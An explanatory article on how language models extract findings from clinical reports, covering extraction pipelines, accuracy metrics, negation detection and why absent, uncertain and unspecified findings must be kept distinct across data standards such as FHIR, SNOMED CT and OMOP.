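# How reliably language models extract findings from clinical text, and why absent, uncertain and unspecified findings must be kept apart

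## From a written report to a table of fields

Clinical information extraction turns the prose of a medical record into data that a computer can sort and count. The input is a document such as a radiology report, a pathology report or a discharge summary. The output is a row of fields, each holding the value for one measurement or finding. A finding is any symptom, sign, disease or image feature that a report may mention. Since about 2022, hospitals and researchers have been using large language models (LLMs) for this work. These are the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

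Each finding in the table needs one of four statuses. A finding is present if the writer of the report states that the patient has it, absent if the writer rules it out explicitly or by clear implication, uncertain if the writer mentions it but leaves the question open, and unspecified if the writer includes nothing relevant to it. An LLM can return a complete row with the wrong status, and nothing in the row will show the mistake.

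### Why the facts sit in prose, and who wants them as fields

Electronic records let clinicians pick diagnoses from a coded list, but clinicians often don't use it. McErlean, Ross and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at University College London Hospitals for *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*. Over 85% rated structured recording as important, but only 18 of 39 always or usually used the coded problem list in outpatient clinics, and 10 of 40 did so on ward rounds. Every clinician the team observed in clinic preferred to type free text.

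Physicians interviewed for *Exploring Physicians' Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* named speed and flexibility among the reasons for writing prose. Ford, Carroll and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*, add that codes leave little room for doubt. A doctor who suspects a diagnosis must either code it, perhaps too early, or leave it out, whereas in a sentence they can write "possibly". Doctors therefore wrote prose partly because it let them express uncertainty, which a table handles badly.

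Cancer registries have the most urgent need for these fields. American registrars must record over 1.9 million new cases a year, according to *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) reports that each case takes several hours to read and that researchers wait up to three years for the pooled data. The work has proved hard to automate. Nebraska Medicine, a health system, dropped an AI registry tool whose accuracy had peaked near 80%, according to *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026).

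Clinical researchers read charts for similar reasons, usually to find every patient with some condition. In the studies that Ford and colleagues reviewed, algorithms using codes alone identified a median of 62% of true cases, and adding information from the text raised the median to 78%. Extracting this information takes work even with a modern LLM. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, built an extraction tool with seven cancer research teams, who tried it on fourteen tasks. Only two tasks didn't need significant rework, and handling uncertainty in the notes was a recurring difficulty.

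Risk scores are also calculated from fields. The HEART score for chest pain adds up points from a handful of inputs and classifies the patient as low (0–3), moderate (4–6) or high risk (7 or more). Vera Zúñiga (2026) programmed it and five other calculators in *Unknown is not normal*. Software that computes such a score from a note has to handle every input, including those the note omits.

Developers of imaging AI need hundreds of thousands of labelled images to train their systems, and radiologists' reports are the cheapest source of labels. *RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to structure the reports of 203,602 chest X-ray examinations from a Munich hospital. A registrar can reopen a doubtful case, but an archive of that size is too large for people to reread.

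### The pipeline, step by step

Many reports arrive as PDFs, so a script first extracts the text. The pipeline in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) also used font and layout to discard non-clinical content. Long records also need to be shortened. Patients in the study by Fuchs and colleagues had a median of 202 reports each, too many for a model to read well, so the team kept five report types from a window around the diagnosis, which left a median of 39. The model can't extract a finding that is mentioned only in a discarded report.

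The developer next gives the model a schema, a list of fields and the values each may take, either in the prompt or through the software that runs the model. Schemas vary a lot in size. Drexel and colleagues had two radiologists design one with 19 concepts. Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Registrar*, defined 192 fields across ten cancers, and Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, took 185 from a research spreadsheet for ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The permitted values matter more than the number of fields. For organs and diseases, the Munich schema has four codes: 0 for no information, 1 for normal or absent, 2 for ambiguous or borderline, and 3 for clearly pathological. For devices such as pacemakers, it has only "present" and "not present", so a report that never mentions a pacemaker must be coded as "not present".

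The model then reads the report and writes its answer, usually in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each field name with a value. A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt and repair what comes back. With constrained decoding, a stricter method, the software blocks any continuation that would break the schema as the model generates its answer piece by piece, so a misspelt field or a forbidden value cannot appear. *Can large language models unlock discrete data in ophthalmic diagnostic reports?* (2026) used both methods with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt-only version produced loose text that needed converting, while the constrained version produced valid JSON directly. Technical failures can still occur at this step. When Fuchs and colleagues asked their models to submit answers through a software tool, GPT-OSS-120b failed about one call in four, so they had it write JSON at the end of an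 ordinary reply and extracted it with pattern matching.

The next step is to validate the model's output. The Munich program checks that the output is readable JSON and fits the schema. If either check fails, the program sends the model a corrective message and tries again at a higher reasoning effort. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) drops any field that is not in the schema. Vera Zúñiga checks each value against the note. The model must copy out the shortest passage that supports the value, and if the code cannot find that exact passage in the note, the value becomes "unknown".

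Normalisation brings variants of the same answer into one form. Typical repairs are correcting the separators in a date or adding a missing full stop to a tumour-site code. Li and colleagues also converted zeros, "NA" and empty strings to a common missing-value marker. In some of their fields, these values stood for "not detected" as well as "not recorded", so the conversion merged absent findings with unspecified ones.

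Finally, the program stores the row in a database. Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues used REDCap, which is widely used in clinical research (*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, 2026). If the program doesn't store the supporting passage too, anyone who uses the row later sees only the value.

These checks are good at catching formatting errors but miss most misreadings of the report. In the endometriosis study, the best model, with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got 86.0% of fields right, against 98.4% for a research assistant. It got 97.3% of dates right but only 77.3% of categorical fields, where it had to interpret negation and match synonyms to a fixed vocabulary. Li and colleagues note that these errors were correctly formatted, so a format check would not catch them. This can happen in any sample, though the exact gap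 may not hold elsewhere, because the study covered only 49 reports from one Canadian clinic and no model above 20 billion parameters.

### One report, four fields

Take an invented chest X-ray report:

> Heart size normal. No pleural effusion. Patchy opacity at the right base, possibly pneumonia.

Suppose the schema has four fields: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumonia, and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The last column of the table gives the matching code from the Munich scheme.

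| Field | Wording in the report | Status | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | "Heart size normal" | absent | 1 |
| Pleural effusion | "No pleural effusion" | absent | 1 |
| Pneumonia | "possibly pneumonia" | uncertain | 2 |
| Pneumothorax | none | unspecified | 0 |

As JSON, the row is `{"cardiomegaly": "absent", "pleural_effusion": "absent", "pneumonia": "uncertain", "pneumothorax": "unspecified"}`. If the last value were changed to "absent", the JSON would still be valid, with a permitted value in every field. The new value may even be true of the patient, since a radiologist who saw a pneumothorax would be unlikely to leave it out, but the radiologist did not write that pneumothorax was absent.

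These cases all occur in ordinary reports. Of the 200 reports that Drexel and colleagues selected for checking, 77 gave no information on pneumothorax, 111 described it as absent, 4 were ambiguous and 8 described it as clearly present. For pneumonia, more reports were ambiguous (27) than clearly positive (10). The team chose 66 of the 200 to cover rare devices and diseases, so the proportions differ somewhat from those in the full archive.

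### Counting right and wrong answers

To score a system, researchers compare its output with a reference standard, a set of answers that people have checked. Passweg and colleagues had two people code each of 400 German radiology reports from cancer patients, recording whether each body region contained a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere. A senior oncologist settled disagreements. On the 300 test reports, the best model, gpt-oss:120b, gave the answers below. The study published percentages, and the counts shown here reproduce them.

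| | Reference: present | Reference: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model: present | 144 | 15 |
| Model: absent | 49 | 2,426 |

Six measures come out of such a table:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 2,570 of 2,634, or 97.6%.
- Precision is the share of the model's "present" answers that are right: 144 of 159, or 90.6%.
- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of truly present findings that the model caught: 144 of 193, or 74.6%.
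- Specificity is the share of truly absent findings that the model marked absent: 2,426 of 2,441, or 99.4%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 81.8%.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for luck, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), here (0.976 − 0.875) / (1 − 0.875), or about 0.81.

The model was right 97.6% of the time even though it missed a quarter of the metastases, because regions without metastases outnumbered regions with them by more than twelve to one. The human coders' agreement shows the same effect. They agreed with each other on 96.6% of the metastasis items, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77.

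These measures suit a field with two values. For a field with four, researchers usually compute F1 for each status and take the plain average, called macro F1. Drexel and colleagues report a median macro F1 of 0.89 across their labelled fields, with a range from 0.71 to 0.99. Their readers corrected the model's proposals instead of starting from a blank form, which could inflate the scores, though perhaps not by much. When Chow and colleagues had pathologists label reports with and without a model's draft, kappa differed by an average of only 0.015.

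### From hand-written rules to language models

Early systems used hand-written rules. NegEx, an algorithm from 2001, looks for trigger words such as "no" near a finding, and researchers combined it and similar algorithms with dictionary searches. Ford and colleagues reviewed 67 studies from 2000 to 2015, of which 45 used rules, 16 used keyword search alone and 6 used machine learning or a hybrid. They found no clear difference in accuracy between rules and machine learning. Trained classifiers spread during the 2010s. According to *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* (2025), the early ones learned from annotated examples but still relied on hand-chosen features of the text, and performance jumped with the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. General-purpose LLMs reduced the work of annotation because they need few examples or none. *Large language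 models are few-shot clinical information extractors*, a 2022 paper by Agrawal and colleagues that Li and colleagues cite, was an early demonstration of this.

*Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System* (2025) describes rule-based systems as still common in industry, where users value being able to see why a system gave an answer. Rules can also work very well on a narrow task. The hand-written parser behind *Pre-AF 13* (2026), a heart-rhythm risk score drawn from discharge reports, reached a mean F1 of 0.98 on its yes-or-no features. But *Natural Language Processing for Cardiology* (2025) describes LLMs as the leading approach in the field as a whole.

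Some teams send clinical text to a commercial LLM such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2. Others download an open-weight model, usually gpt-oss, Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Gemma, and run it on the hospital's own machines, mostly for privacy. *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B* points out that patient text needs either a secure cloud service or local hardware. With local hardware, the text never leaves the hospital.

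The accuracy a hospital loses by running a model locally depends on the task. On registry fields with few possible values, Fuchs and colleagues found GPT-OSS-120b within two points of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in F1. The gap was wider in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction*, where the best F1 was 80.4% for GPT-5.2 and 73.2% for Llama 4. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested 15 open models on reports in three languages and found that size made little difference except among the smallest models. On a scale with a maximum of 1, models under 4 billion parameters averaged 0.57, those between 4 and 40 billion averaged 0.77, and those above 150 billion averaged 0.78. Models specialised for medicine scored 0.73, slightly worse than general ones.

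A small model can improve considerably with a little training. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained further on labelled reports got every field right in 90.0% of reports, which is much harder than getting 90% of fields right.

Most of these figures are for models that are no longer new. The comparison by Passweg and colleagues came out in August 2026, but its five models date from December 2024 to August 2025.

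## What absent and unspecified mean

In the invented chest X-ray report, pleural effusion counts as absent and pneumothorax as unspecified, though the patient may well have had neither. These values describe what the radiologist wrote, and only indirectly what was in the patient's chest.

The simplest way to tell absent from unspecified is to look for a passage that rules the finding out. If a report says "No pleural effusion" and doesn't mention pneumothorax, pleural effusion is absent and pneumothorax is unspecified. Coding pneumothorax as absent would rely only on outside knowledge of how radiologists write.

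The difference also matters when more information arrives. If a CT scan from the same hour shows an effusion, it contradicts the X-ray report and someone should find out why, but a pneumothorax on the scan would not contradict the report, because the radiologist didn't mention one. A doctor who sees "unspecified" in a field knows to look elsewhere, whereas "absent" suggests that somebody has already checked.

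In the post *Negative information in OMOP CDM*, a contributor to the forum of OHDSI, a network of researchers who study large collections of health records, calls this a first-day lesson in medical informatics. The contributor adds that most health records fall short of it because they tend to include only what is present.

### Reading silence as "no"

The closed-world assumption is the rule that whatever is not stated is false. People apply it to any list they believe is complete. A traveller who finds no 3 a.m. train in the timetable rightly concludes that there isn't one, because the timetable lists every train.

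Some programming languages build the rule into the word "not". In Prolog, a logic programming language, a program is a collection of facts and rules, and "not p" succeeds whenever the search for a proof of p fails. Logicians call this negation as failure. Suppose a developer enters the invented report as a single fact and then asks whether the patient is free of pneumothorax (`\+` is Prolog's "not"):

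```
finding(opacity).

?- \+ finding(pneumothorax).
true.
```

Prolog also returns "true" for gallstones and for a broken hip, neither of which the radiologist could have seen on a chest X-ray.

In 1978 the computer scientist Keith Clark worked out when a program can correctly answer "not p" because it failed to prove p. Roughly, every "if" in the program must mean "if and only if", so that the listed facts are the only ones. For a clinical report, that would mean the patient has only the findings the radiologist listed, which no radiologist would claim. Michael Gelfond showed in 1987 that "not p" also has a weaker reading, "p cannot be shown". Under that reading the patient may or may not have the finding, which is close to what unspecified means.

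Later logic languages offer both kinds of "not". A finding is present if the program can prove it, absent if the program can prove its negation (because someone stated it), and unspecified if the program can prove neither. Hedged findings need additional constructs. The closed-world assumption becomes an optional rule that p is false if the program can't prove p. A developer can include that rule for pneumothorax on a chest X-ray and leave it out for gallstones. In a schema that offers only "present" and "not present", like the Munich one for pacemakers, the rule applies to every report, whether or not anyone chose it.

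Researchers who work with hospital databases have tried to limit the assumption that an event with no record did not happen. OMOP is a common table layout into which hospitals convert their records, so that one analysis can run on all of them. OHDSI, which maintains OMOP, requires at least one "observation period" for each patient. During this period, events that happened should be on record, so a missing record should mean that the event did not happen. OHDSI warns that outside this period, a missing record is no evidence that nothing happened.

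The weak point is how people set these periods. Insurers have enrolment dates, but most hospital systems have nothing similar, so developers often run the period from a patient's first recorded event to the last. If a patient visited a hospital in 2015 and 2024 but was treated elsewhere for a heart attack in 2019, the database would then imply that the heart attack never happened. OHDSI asks for periods with a high capture rate, but two visits nine years apart can't show that events between them were captured.

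### Why a report is silent

A report might lack a line about a finding for several reasons, which have quite different implications for the patient. The fullest official list of these reasons is *ValueSet data-absent-reason*, which has 15 codes for why an expected value is missing. It is published by HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. The table matches the most common clinical reasons to these codes.

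| Reason for the silence | Example | Nearest FHIR code |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked | The doctor never asked about family history | not-asked (not-performed for a test) |
| Somebody looked but couldn't tell | Fluid hid the edge of the heart | unknown |
| Somebody asked, but the patient didn't know | An adopted patient couldn't describe their parents' illnesses | asked-unknown |
| The writer left it out because it was normal | The ribs looked fine, so the radiologist skipped them | none |
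| The information is in another document | A nurse wrote the allergy on a separate chart | none |

There is no code for "left out because normal", which is probably the most common reason a radiology report doesn't mention a finding. The gap is understandable, because someone who designs an electronic form can often record why a box is empty, but someone reading a finished report usually can't tell why a finding is missing. A report that doesn't mention the ribs looks the same whether or not the radiologist checked them. An extraction schema therefore shouldn't require a model to give the reason unless the writer stated one. "Unspecified" covers all five rows of the table, and the reader has to infer the reason from knowledge of how such reports are produced.

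Sometimes the radiologist states that a finding could not be assessed, as in "The cardiac size cannot be evaluated." This raises the question of heart size and leaves it open, so cardiomegaly counts as uncertain under the definitions used here. But unlike "possibly pneumonia," the sentence gives no hint of disease. A schema with a separate "not assessable" value would capture this difference better.

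Many schemas distinguish fewer cases. In *MOSAIC*, Schiavone, Fraccaro and colleagues (2025) tested compact language models on seven sets of labelled radiology reports, adapting the prompt to each set's labels. One French set has labels only for findings that the report mentions positively. Its prompt allowed two values: 1 for an abnormality that the radiologist mentioned, even with uncertainty, and −1 for one that the radiologist either denied or did not mention. The prompt includes the sentence about cardiac size as an example of a 1, alongside "A large pleural effusion". A model that follows these instructions codes a heart that could not be assessed as if it were abnormal, and its output does not distinguish a denied pneumothorax from an unmentioned one.

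The team was matching labels that other people had made, and such labels are common. Four of the seven datasets have no value for a finding that the text says is absent. MIMIC-CXR, a widely used American dataset, has separate values for present, absent, uncertain and unspecified findings.

### When silence is evidence of absence

Readers of clinical notes sometimes have to infer that a finding is absent because the notes don't mention it, since clinicians write too few explicit denials. In *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records*, Dong, Delange and colleagues (2026) had specialists label 12,119 sentences from the notes of a French hospital. The writer stated that the patient had COPD, a chronic lung disease, in 388 of those sentences and ruled it out in only one. Anyone who wants to find patients without COPD in those notes therefore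 has to infer most of them from silence. HL7's *Resource Condition*, the FHIR guidance on diagnoses, states that electronic records generally don't contain assertions that a patient lacks a condition.

A reader can safely infer that an unmentioned finding is absent if four conditions hold: somebody looked for it, the examination would have shown it, the writer would have thought it worth mentioning, and the writer would have mentioned it in this document. Any of these can fail, though all four usually hold for a large pneumothorax on a chest X-ray.

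If a note about a broken wrist doesn't mention cancer in the family, the omission isn't evidence about the patient's relatives, because the doctor had little reason to ask. Whether anyone checked for a finding depends on the type of document and on why the patient came, and a model given only the text may lack both pieces of information.

Even a careful radiologist can't find what the examination doesn't show. An X-ray of a patient lying flat can miss a small pneumothorax, because the air spreads out across the front of the chest. A blood clot in the lungs usually doesn't show on a plain X-ray. If the radiologist doesn't mention a clot, that is no evidence against one when the examination was an X-ray, but it is good evidence when it was a CT scan designed to find clots.

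Writers also leave out things they have seen. A radiologist asked about pneumonia may notice an old, healed rib fracture and not mention it because it has no bearing on the question. The omission does no harm to the doctor treating the pneumonia, but it would badly mislead a researcher counting old fractures as a sign of weak bones.

Finally, the information may be somewhere else. HL7 tells developers that an allergy needs its own type of record, not just an entry among the patient's conditions, if software is to act on it. A program that reads only the conditions may therefore find no allergies in a patient who has several. The shorter the text, the more likely it is that the information is elsewhere. Dong and colleagues drew 1,200 of their sentences at random from the notes of bladder cancer patients, and only nine gave the patient's smoking status, even though smoking is the leading known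 cause of the disease. The same problem arises when a pipeline discards whole reports before the model reads them, as Fuchs and colleagues' pipeline did to shorten long records.

A little probability shows how these conditions combine. Let p be the share of such patients who have the finding, and d the chance that the report mentions it if they do. Let q be the chance that the report is silent if they don't. Then

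P(finding | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of patients have the finding and that each of the four conditions holds 95% of the time, given that the ones before it hold. Then d is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. If radiologists never deny the finding, q is 1, and silence lowers the chance that the patient has the finding from 5% to about 1%. If nobody looked, d is 0, and the chance stays at 5%.

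If radiologists explicitly deny the finding in six out of ten patients who don't have it, then q is 0.4, and a patient whose report doesn't mention the finding has a 2.4% chance of having it. If they deny it in more than about 81% of such patients, a report that doesn't mention it raises the chance above the original 5%, because radiologists then omit the finding more often when it is present than when it is absent. So an omission is most reassuring for findings that radiologists mention only when they see them. Pneumothorax isn't one of those, at least in Munich, where radiologists explicitly denied it in over half of the reports that Drexel and colleagues checked.

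It seems better to have the model extract "unspecified" and let whoever uses the table convert it, field by field, in a separate column. Converting unspecified to absent is reasonable for many purposes, since a 1% error is small and most people who use the data want a yes or a no. But the right rule depends on the finding, the type of examination and the use of the data, and a risk calculator may need a stricter rule than a headcount does. Users can make the conversion at any time, but if the model has already made it, nobody can undo it without going back to the reports.

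### Denials without the word "no"

Writers often rule out a finding without naming it, as "heart size normal" rules out an enlarged heart. In harder cases, it helps to imagine the writer adding the finding in the next sentence. The finding is absent if the two sentences would contradict each other, and unspecified if both could be true. The same phrase usually gives different results for different fields.

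| Wording | Absent | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| "Lungs are clear" | consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) | pleural effusion |
| "No acute abnormality" | new rib fracture | old, healed rib fracture |
| "Heart is unremarkable" | cardiomegaly | narrowed heart arteries |
| "Gallbladder surgically absent" | stones in the gallbladder | stones in the bile duct |

"Clear lungs" rules out consolidation but not a pleural effusion, which lies outside the lung. A radiologist could write "Old fracture of the left sixth rib. No acute abnormality" without contradiction, so "no acute abnormality" on its own doesn't rule out an old fracture. It does rule out a new one, if the image would show it.

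"Unremarkable" is harder to interpret, because doctors differ on what is worth remarking on. When it describes one organ, it rules out any disease the examiner would have seen there. When it describes a whole examination, it rules out a large effusion but not necessarily a small scar from an old infection, which many radiologists would ignore. There is no exact boundary between the findings it rules out and those it doesn't, so the schema's designers have to choose one and write it down.

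In the gallbladder example, "absent" refers to the organ, but a program that matches words could easily attach it to a disease. If the schema has a field for previous gallbladder surgery, that field should be "present". A field for gallbladder wall thickness has no correct value, and FHIR does have a suitable code for this case, "not-applicable", which HL7 illustrates with the date of a man's last menstrual period.

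Template text can make a record wrong even when the extraction is correct. Record software often fills in an examination section with stock sentences such as "No heart murmur", which the doctor is supposed to edit. If the doctor leaves that sentence in without listening to the heart, the status is still absent, because the text contains the denial. Nobody could discover the error from that note alone, but the same sentence repeated word for word in hundreds of notes would be a clue, which is another reason to store the supporting passage next to the value.

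Specialists disagree about implied statuses too. When Dong and colleagues had two specialists label sentences for heart failure, the specialists' agreement in the second round was only 57%, below the 80% the team required. They had been confusing related concepts, so the team listed the ambiguous terms, settled them with a medical expert and had the affected sentences corrected. Even then, the classifier the team trained labelled heart failure as absent in a sentence about a "preserved ventricular ejection fraction", which means that the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. "Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction" is a common diagnosis, so the phrase fails the contradiction test and does not rule out heart failure.

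### How data standards keep or lose the difference

A correctly extracted status can still be lost when it is stored. SNOMED CT, an international dictionary of clinical codes, handles denials with a qualifier called the finding context. According to SNOMED International's *Situation with Explicit Context Defining Attributes*, this qualifier marks a finding as known or unknown and, if known, as present, absent or possible. "No cough" is the finding "cough" with the context "known absent". SNOMED International's *Situation with explicit context modeling* explains that a finding code with no context implies by default that the patient has the finding now, or had it at a stated time. If a program copies the code for cough but drops the qualifier, the new record will therefore imply that the patient has or had a cough.

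SNOMED International's *Clinical Findings with Explicit Context* also gives "No known food allergy" the context "known absent", and explains that the absence is confirmed. But a doctor who writes "no known allergies" usually means that nobody knows of one. The code therefore records Gelfond's stronger "not" when the doctor usually meant the weaker one.

Imaging systems often use DICOM, the standard for medical images. DICOM's *CID 240 Present-Absent* (2026) lists three values, "present", "absent" and "undetermined", with a note that SNOMED CT has no concept meaning specifically that a finding's presence is undetermined. The list has no value for a finding that nobody mentioned, so software would have to leave the item out.

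FHIR keeps more distinctions but spreads them over several places. A diagnosis goes into a record type called Condition, whose verification status can be "refuted". HL7 reserves that value for a condition that clinicians believed was present until later evidence ruled it out, so it doesn't cover every "no" in a report. The effusion in the invented report doesn't qualify, because nobody had thought the patient had one. Answers to checklist questions, such as whether the patient has a history of high blood pressure, belong in a questionnaire or observation record. If the patient denies a condition, the developer can record that in the Condition's note field, which is free text again.

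A correct "refuted" rules out only the finding in that record. In HL7's example, a patient whose wound record is refuted may still have other wounds, whereas an observation that the patient has no wounds rules them all out, at least for the moment.

FHIR does distinguish "none" from "not asked" for a patient's problem list as a whole. If nobody has asked about problems, the system should mark the empty list "notasked". If somebody has asked and found none, HL7 suggests adding a code for "no known problems". Software then has to delete that code when a doctor adds a diagnosis such as diabetes, or the list will show both.

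OMOP loses the most. Its main table for diagnoses, condition_occurrence, is for records that suggest a disease is present. OHDSI tells developers to keep ruled-out diagnoses out of it, though it acknowledges that source data often don't show which diagnoses were ruled out. A patient whose doctor ruled out pneumonia therefore looks the same in this table as one whose doctor never considered it, since neither has a row for pneumonia. Developers can instead record the exclusion in a general-purpose table called observation. If an entry there reads as a positive statement, OHDSI recommends recording the value "Yes" but treats an empty value as equivalent.

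OMOP also has a table for terms that software has extracted from notes, with a flag for whether the patient has or had the condition. According to UCLH's *Alchemist / Critical Care*, the flag is false if the writer denied the condition, but also if the term refers to a relative, is conditional, is something to rule out, or is very uncertain. A separate text field can hold the details. A query that uses only the flag cannot distinguish a firm denial of breast cancer from a mention that the patient's mother had it.

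Converting data from FHIR to OMOP can cause the opposite error, turning an absent condition into a diagnosis. HL7's *Understanding FHIR Modifier Extensions*, part of a draft guide to the conversion, gives an example in which software extracts "pneumonia" from "No evidence of pneumonia". The software correctly stores the negation, but in an extension to the Condition record, so a conversion program that ignores the extension records that the patient has pneumonia. HL7 warns that a refuted condition can become a false diagnosis in the same way, and suggests storing the absence as an observation if it matters clinically. Yet the guide's draft conversion code, HL7's *StructureMap*, copies the diagnosis, its dates and its clinical status but doesn't read the verification status, so it will turn refuted conditions into diagnoses unless a developer filters them out first.

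Chest X-ray researchers have a more compact scheme. CheXpert, a labelled collection that a Stanford team released in 2019, uses 1 for present, 0 for absent, −1 for uncertain and a blank cell for a finding that the report doesn't mention. Irany and Akwafuo (2026), in *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification*, used labels of this kind to train a model on American radiology reports, in which both denied and unmentioned findings were common. The scheme keeps all four statuses, but only a zero versus an empty cell separates absent from unspecified, and most data software can fill every empty cell with a zero in one command. The same number can also mean different things in different schemes. In the French prompt that Schiavone and colleagues wrote, −1 stood for a finding that was denied or not mentioned, so a researcher who combined the two sets of labels without checking would confuse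 uncertain, absent and unspecified findings.

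## How reports deny a finding, and how systems misread the denial

Radiology reports often state what the radiologist did not find. For *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (2026), Weng, Huang and colleagues labelled 6,000 English-language reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. About 15% of the words belonged to denials or to speculation that didn't point to an abnormality. The hospital highlights alarming words such as "fracture" and "metastasis" in its reports. The team warns that when software ignores negation, up to 40% of such highlights can be false alarms, and doctors stop trusting them.

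### Cue and scope

The cue is the word or phrase that negates a finding, such as "no", "denies" or "without", and the scope is the text the cue applies to. Cues are fairly easy to find because writers reuse a small number of them, but scope is harder because writers rarely mark where it ends. In "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", the word "no" applies to the infiltrates (shadows in the lung) but not to the tachycardia (a fast heartbeat).

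That example comes from *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001), which introduced NegEx. A human reader knows that "no" has stopped applying because a new statement about a different test has begun, but NegEx sets that limit by counting words.

### Running NegEx by hand

The original algorithm works on one sentence at a time:

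1. Delete the punctuation.
2. Mark every finding that appears in a medical dictionary.
3. Set aside phrases that only look like denials, such as "gram negative" (a type of bacterium) and "not rule out".
4. Look for a cue. If a finding follows it with at most five words in between, mark the finding absent.
5. Do the same in reverse for a few cues that come after the finding, such as "unlikely".

The team's example of a success is "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema". Its dictionary marked two findings in that phrase, cyanosis (bluish skin) and edema (swelling from fluid). One of its examples of a failure is "no cyanosis and positive edema".

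| Text | Finding | Words after "no" and before the finding | NegEx | Correct status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema" | cyanosis | 0 | absent | absent |
| "no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema" | edema | 3 | absent | absent |
| "no cyanosis and positive edema" | cyanosis | 0 | absent | absent |
| "no cyanosis and positive edema" | edema | 3 | absent | present |

Edema is the fourth word after "no" in both texts, so NegEx must return the same result for both. A human reader can tell from the word "positive" whether edema is present, but NegEx counts "positive" like any other word.

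The limit of five words is a compromise. An earlier program at the same university marked every finding between the cue and the end of the sentence as absent. On 1,235 findings in 1,000 test sentences, it caught 88.3% of the denied findings, but only 68.4% of the findings it marked absent had really been denied. NegEx caught 77.8% of the denied findings, and 84.5% of those it marked absent had been denied. Many of the denials it missed were at the end of long lists. A longer limit would catch some of them but would also wrongly mark more findings as absent.

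Still, 78% is high for such a simple method. Three cues, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of the denials that NegEx identified correctly.

### What ends a scope

Later rule-based systems tried to find the end of the scope directly. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended NegEx with "termination" terms, such as "but", which cut a scope short. In "No fever but productive cough", "but" ends the scope of "No", so the cough is read as present. ConText also checks whether a finding is historical, hypothetical or about someone other than the patient.

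The labelling program in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) applies a negation across a whole clause, until a semicolon, a contrast word or a new assertion ends it. The original NegEx deleted semicolons before it looked for negations, so it would treat "No effusion; cardiomegaly" as "No effusion cardiomegaly" and mark the enlarged heart as absent.

Commas are less helpful because they can either continue a list or end it. The patient has a cough in "No fever, cough for three days" but not in "No fever, cough or chills". Readers can tell from the duration rather than the comma, because they know that nobody gives a duration for a symptom the patient doesn't have.

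Analysing the grammar doesn't always solve the problem. NegBio, a rule-based program from 2018, works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. *PromptRad* (Lin, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on liver CT reports. It recorded liver cancer as present in a patient whose radiologist had written "No obvious hypervascular nodule nor HCC" (HCC, the most common liver cancer). It also did badly on cirrhosis, which radiologists often denied in fragments such as "No liver cirrhosis." The team attributes this to NegBio's reliance on complete sentences.

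The word "not" is particularly difficult because its effect depends on the verb. "We did not detect an infection" denies the infection, but "We did not treat the infection" implies that there was one. NegEx marked 24 findings absent because of "not" and was right about only 14.

### Late denials, double negatives and "rule out"

Some writers name the finding first and deny it afterwards. NegEx missed the denial of a kidney disorder in "nephrotic syndrome was ruled out" because the denial came after the finding. Forms and templates routinely use this order, as in "Pneumothorax: No". If a script loses the line breaks while extracting text from a PDF, two entries may run together as "Pneumothorax: No Pleural effusion: Yes". A program that looks for cues just before a finding will then attach the "No" to the effusion.

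In clinical writing, a double negative rarely means that a finding is present. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" combines "cannot" with "excluded" and leaves pneumonia uncertain. In other phrases, "no" applies to something other than the finding. "No change in the pleural effusion" means that the effusion is still there.

NegEx's list of false denials also caused errors. The list included "no further", so NegEx didn't treat phrases like "no further bleeding" as denials, though the physicians who checked the sentences usually did. The phrase implies that the patient bled earlier but has stopped. Bleeding is therefore absent if the field records the patient's current state and present if it covers the whole hospital stay, so the schema has to specify the period.

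"Rule out" causes the most confusion, because doctors use it both for a result and for a question.

| Wording | Status of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| "Pneumonia was ruled out" | absent |
| "Pneumonia cannot be ruled out" | uncertain |
| "CT to rule out pneumonia" | uncertain |
| "R/O pneumonia" | disputed |

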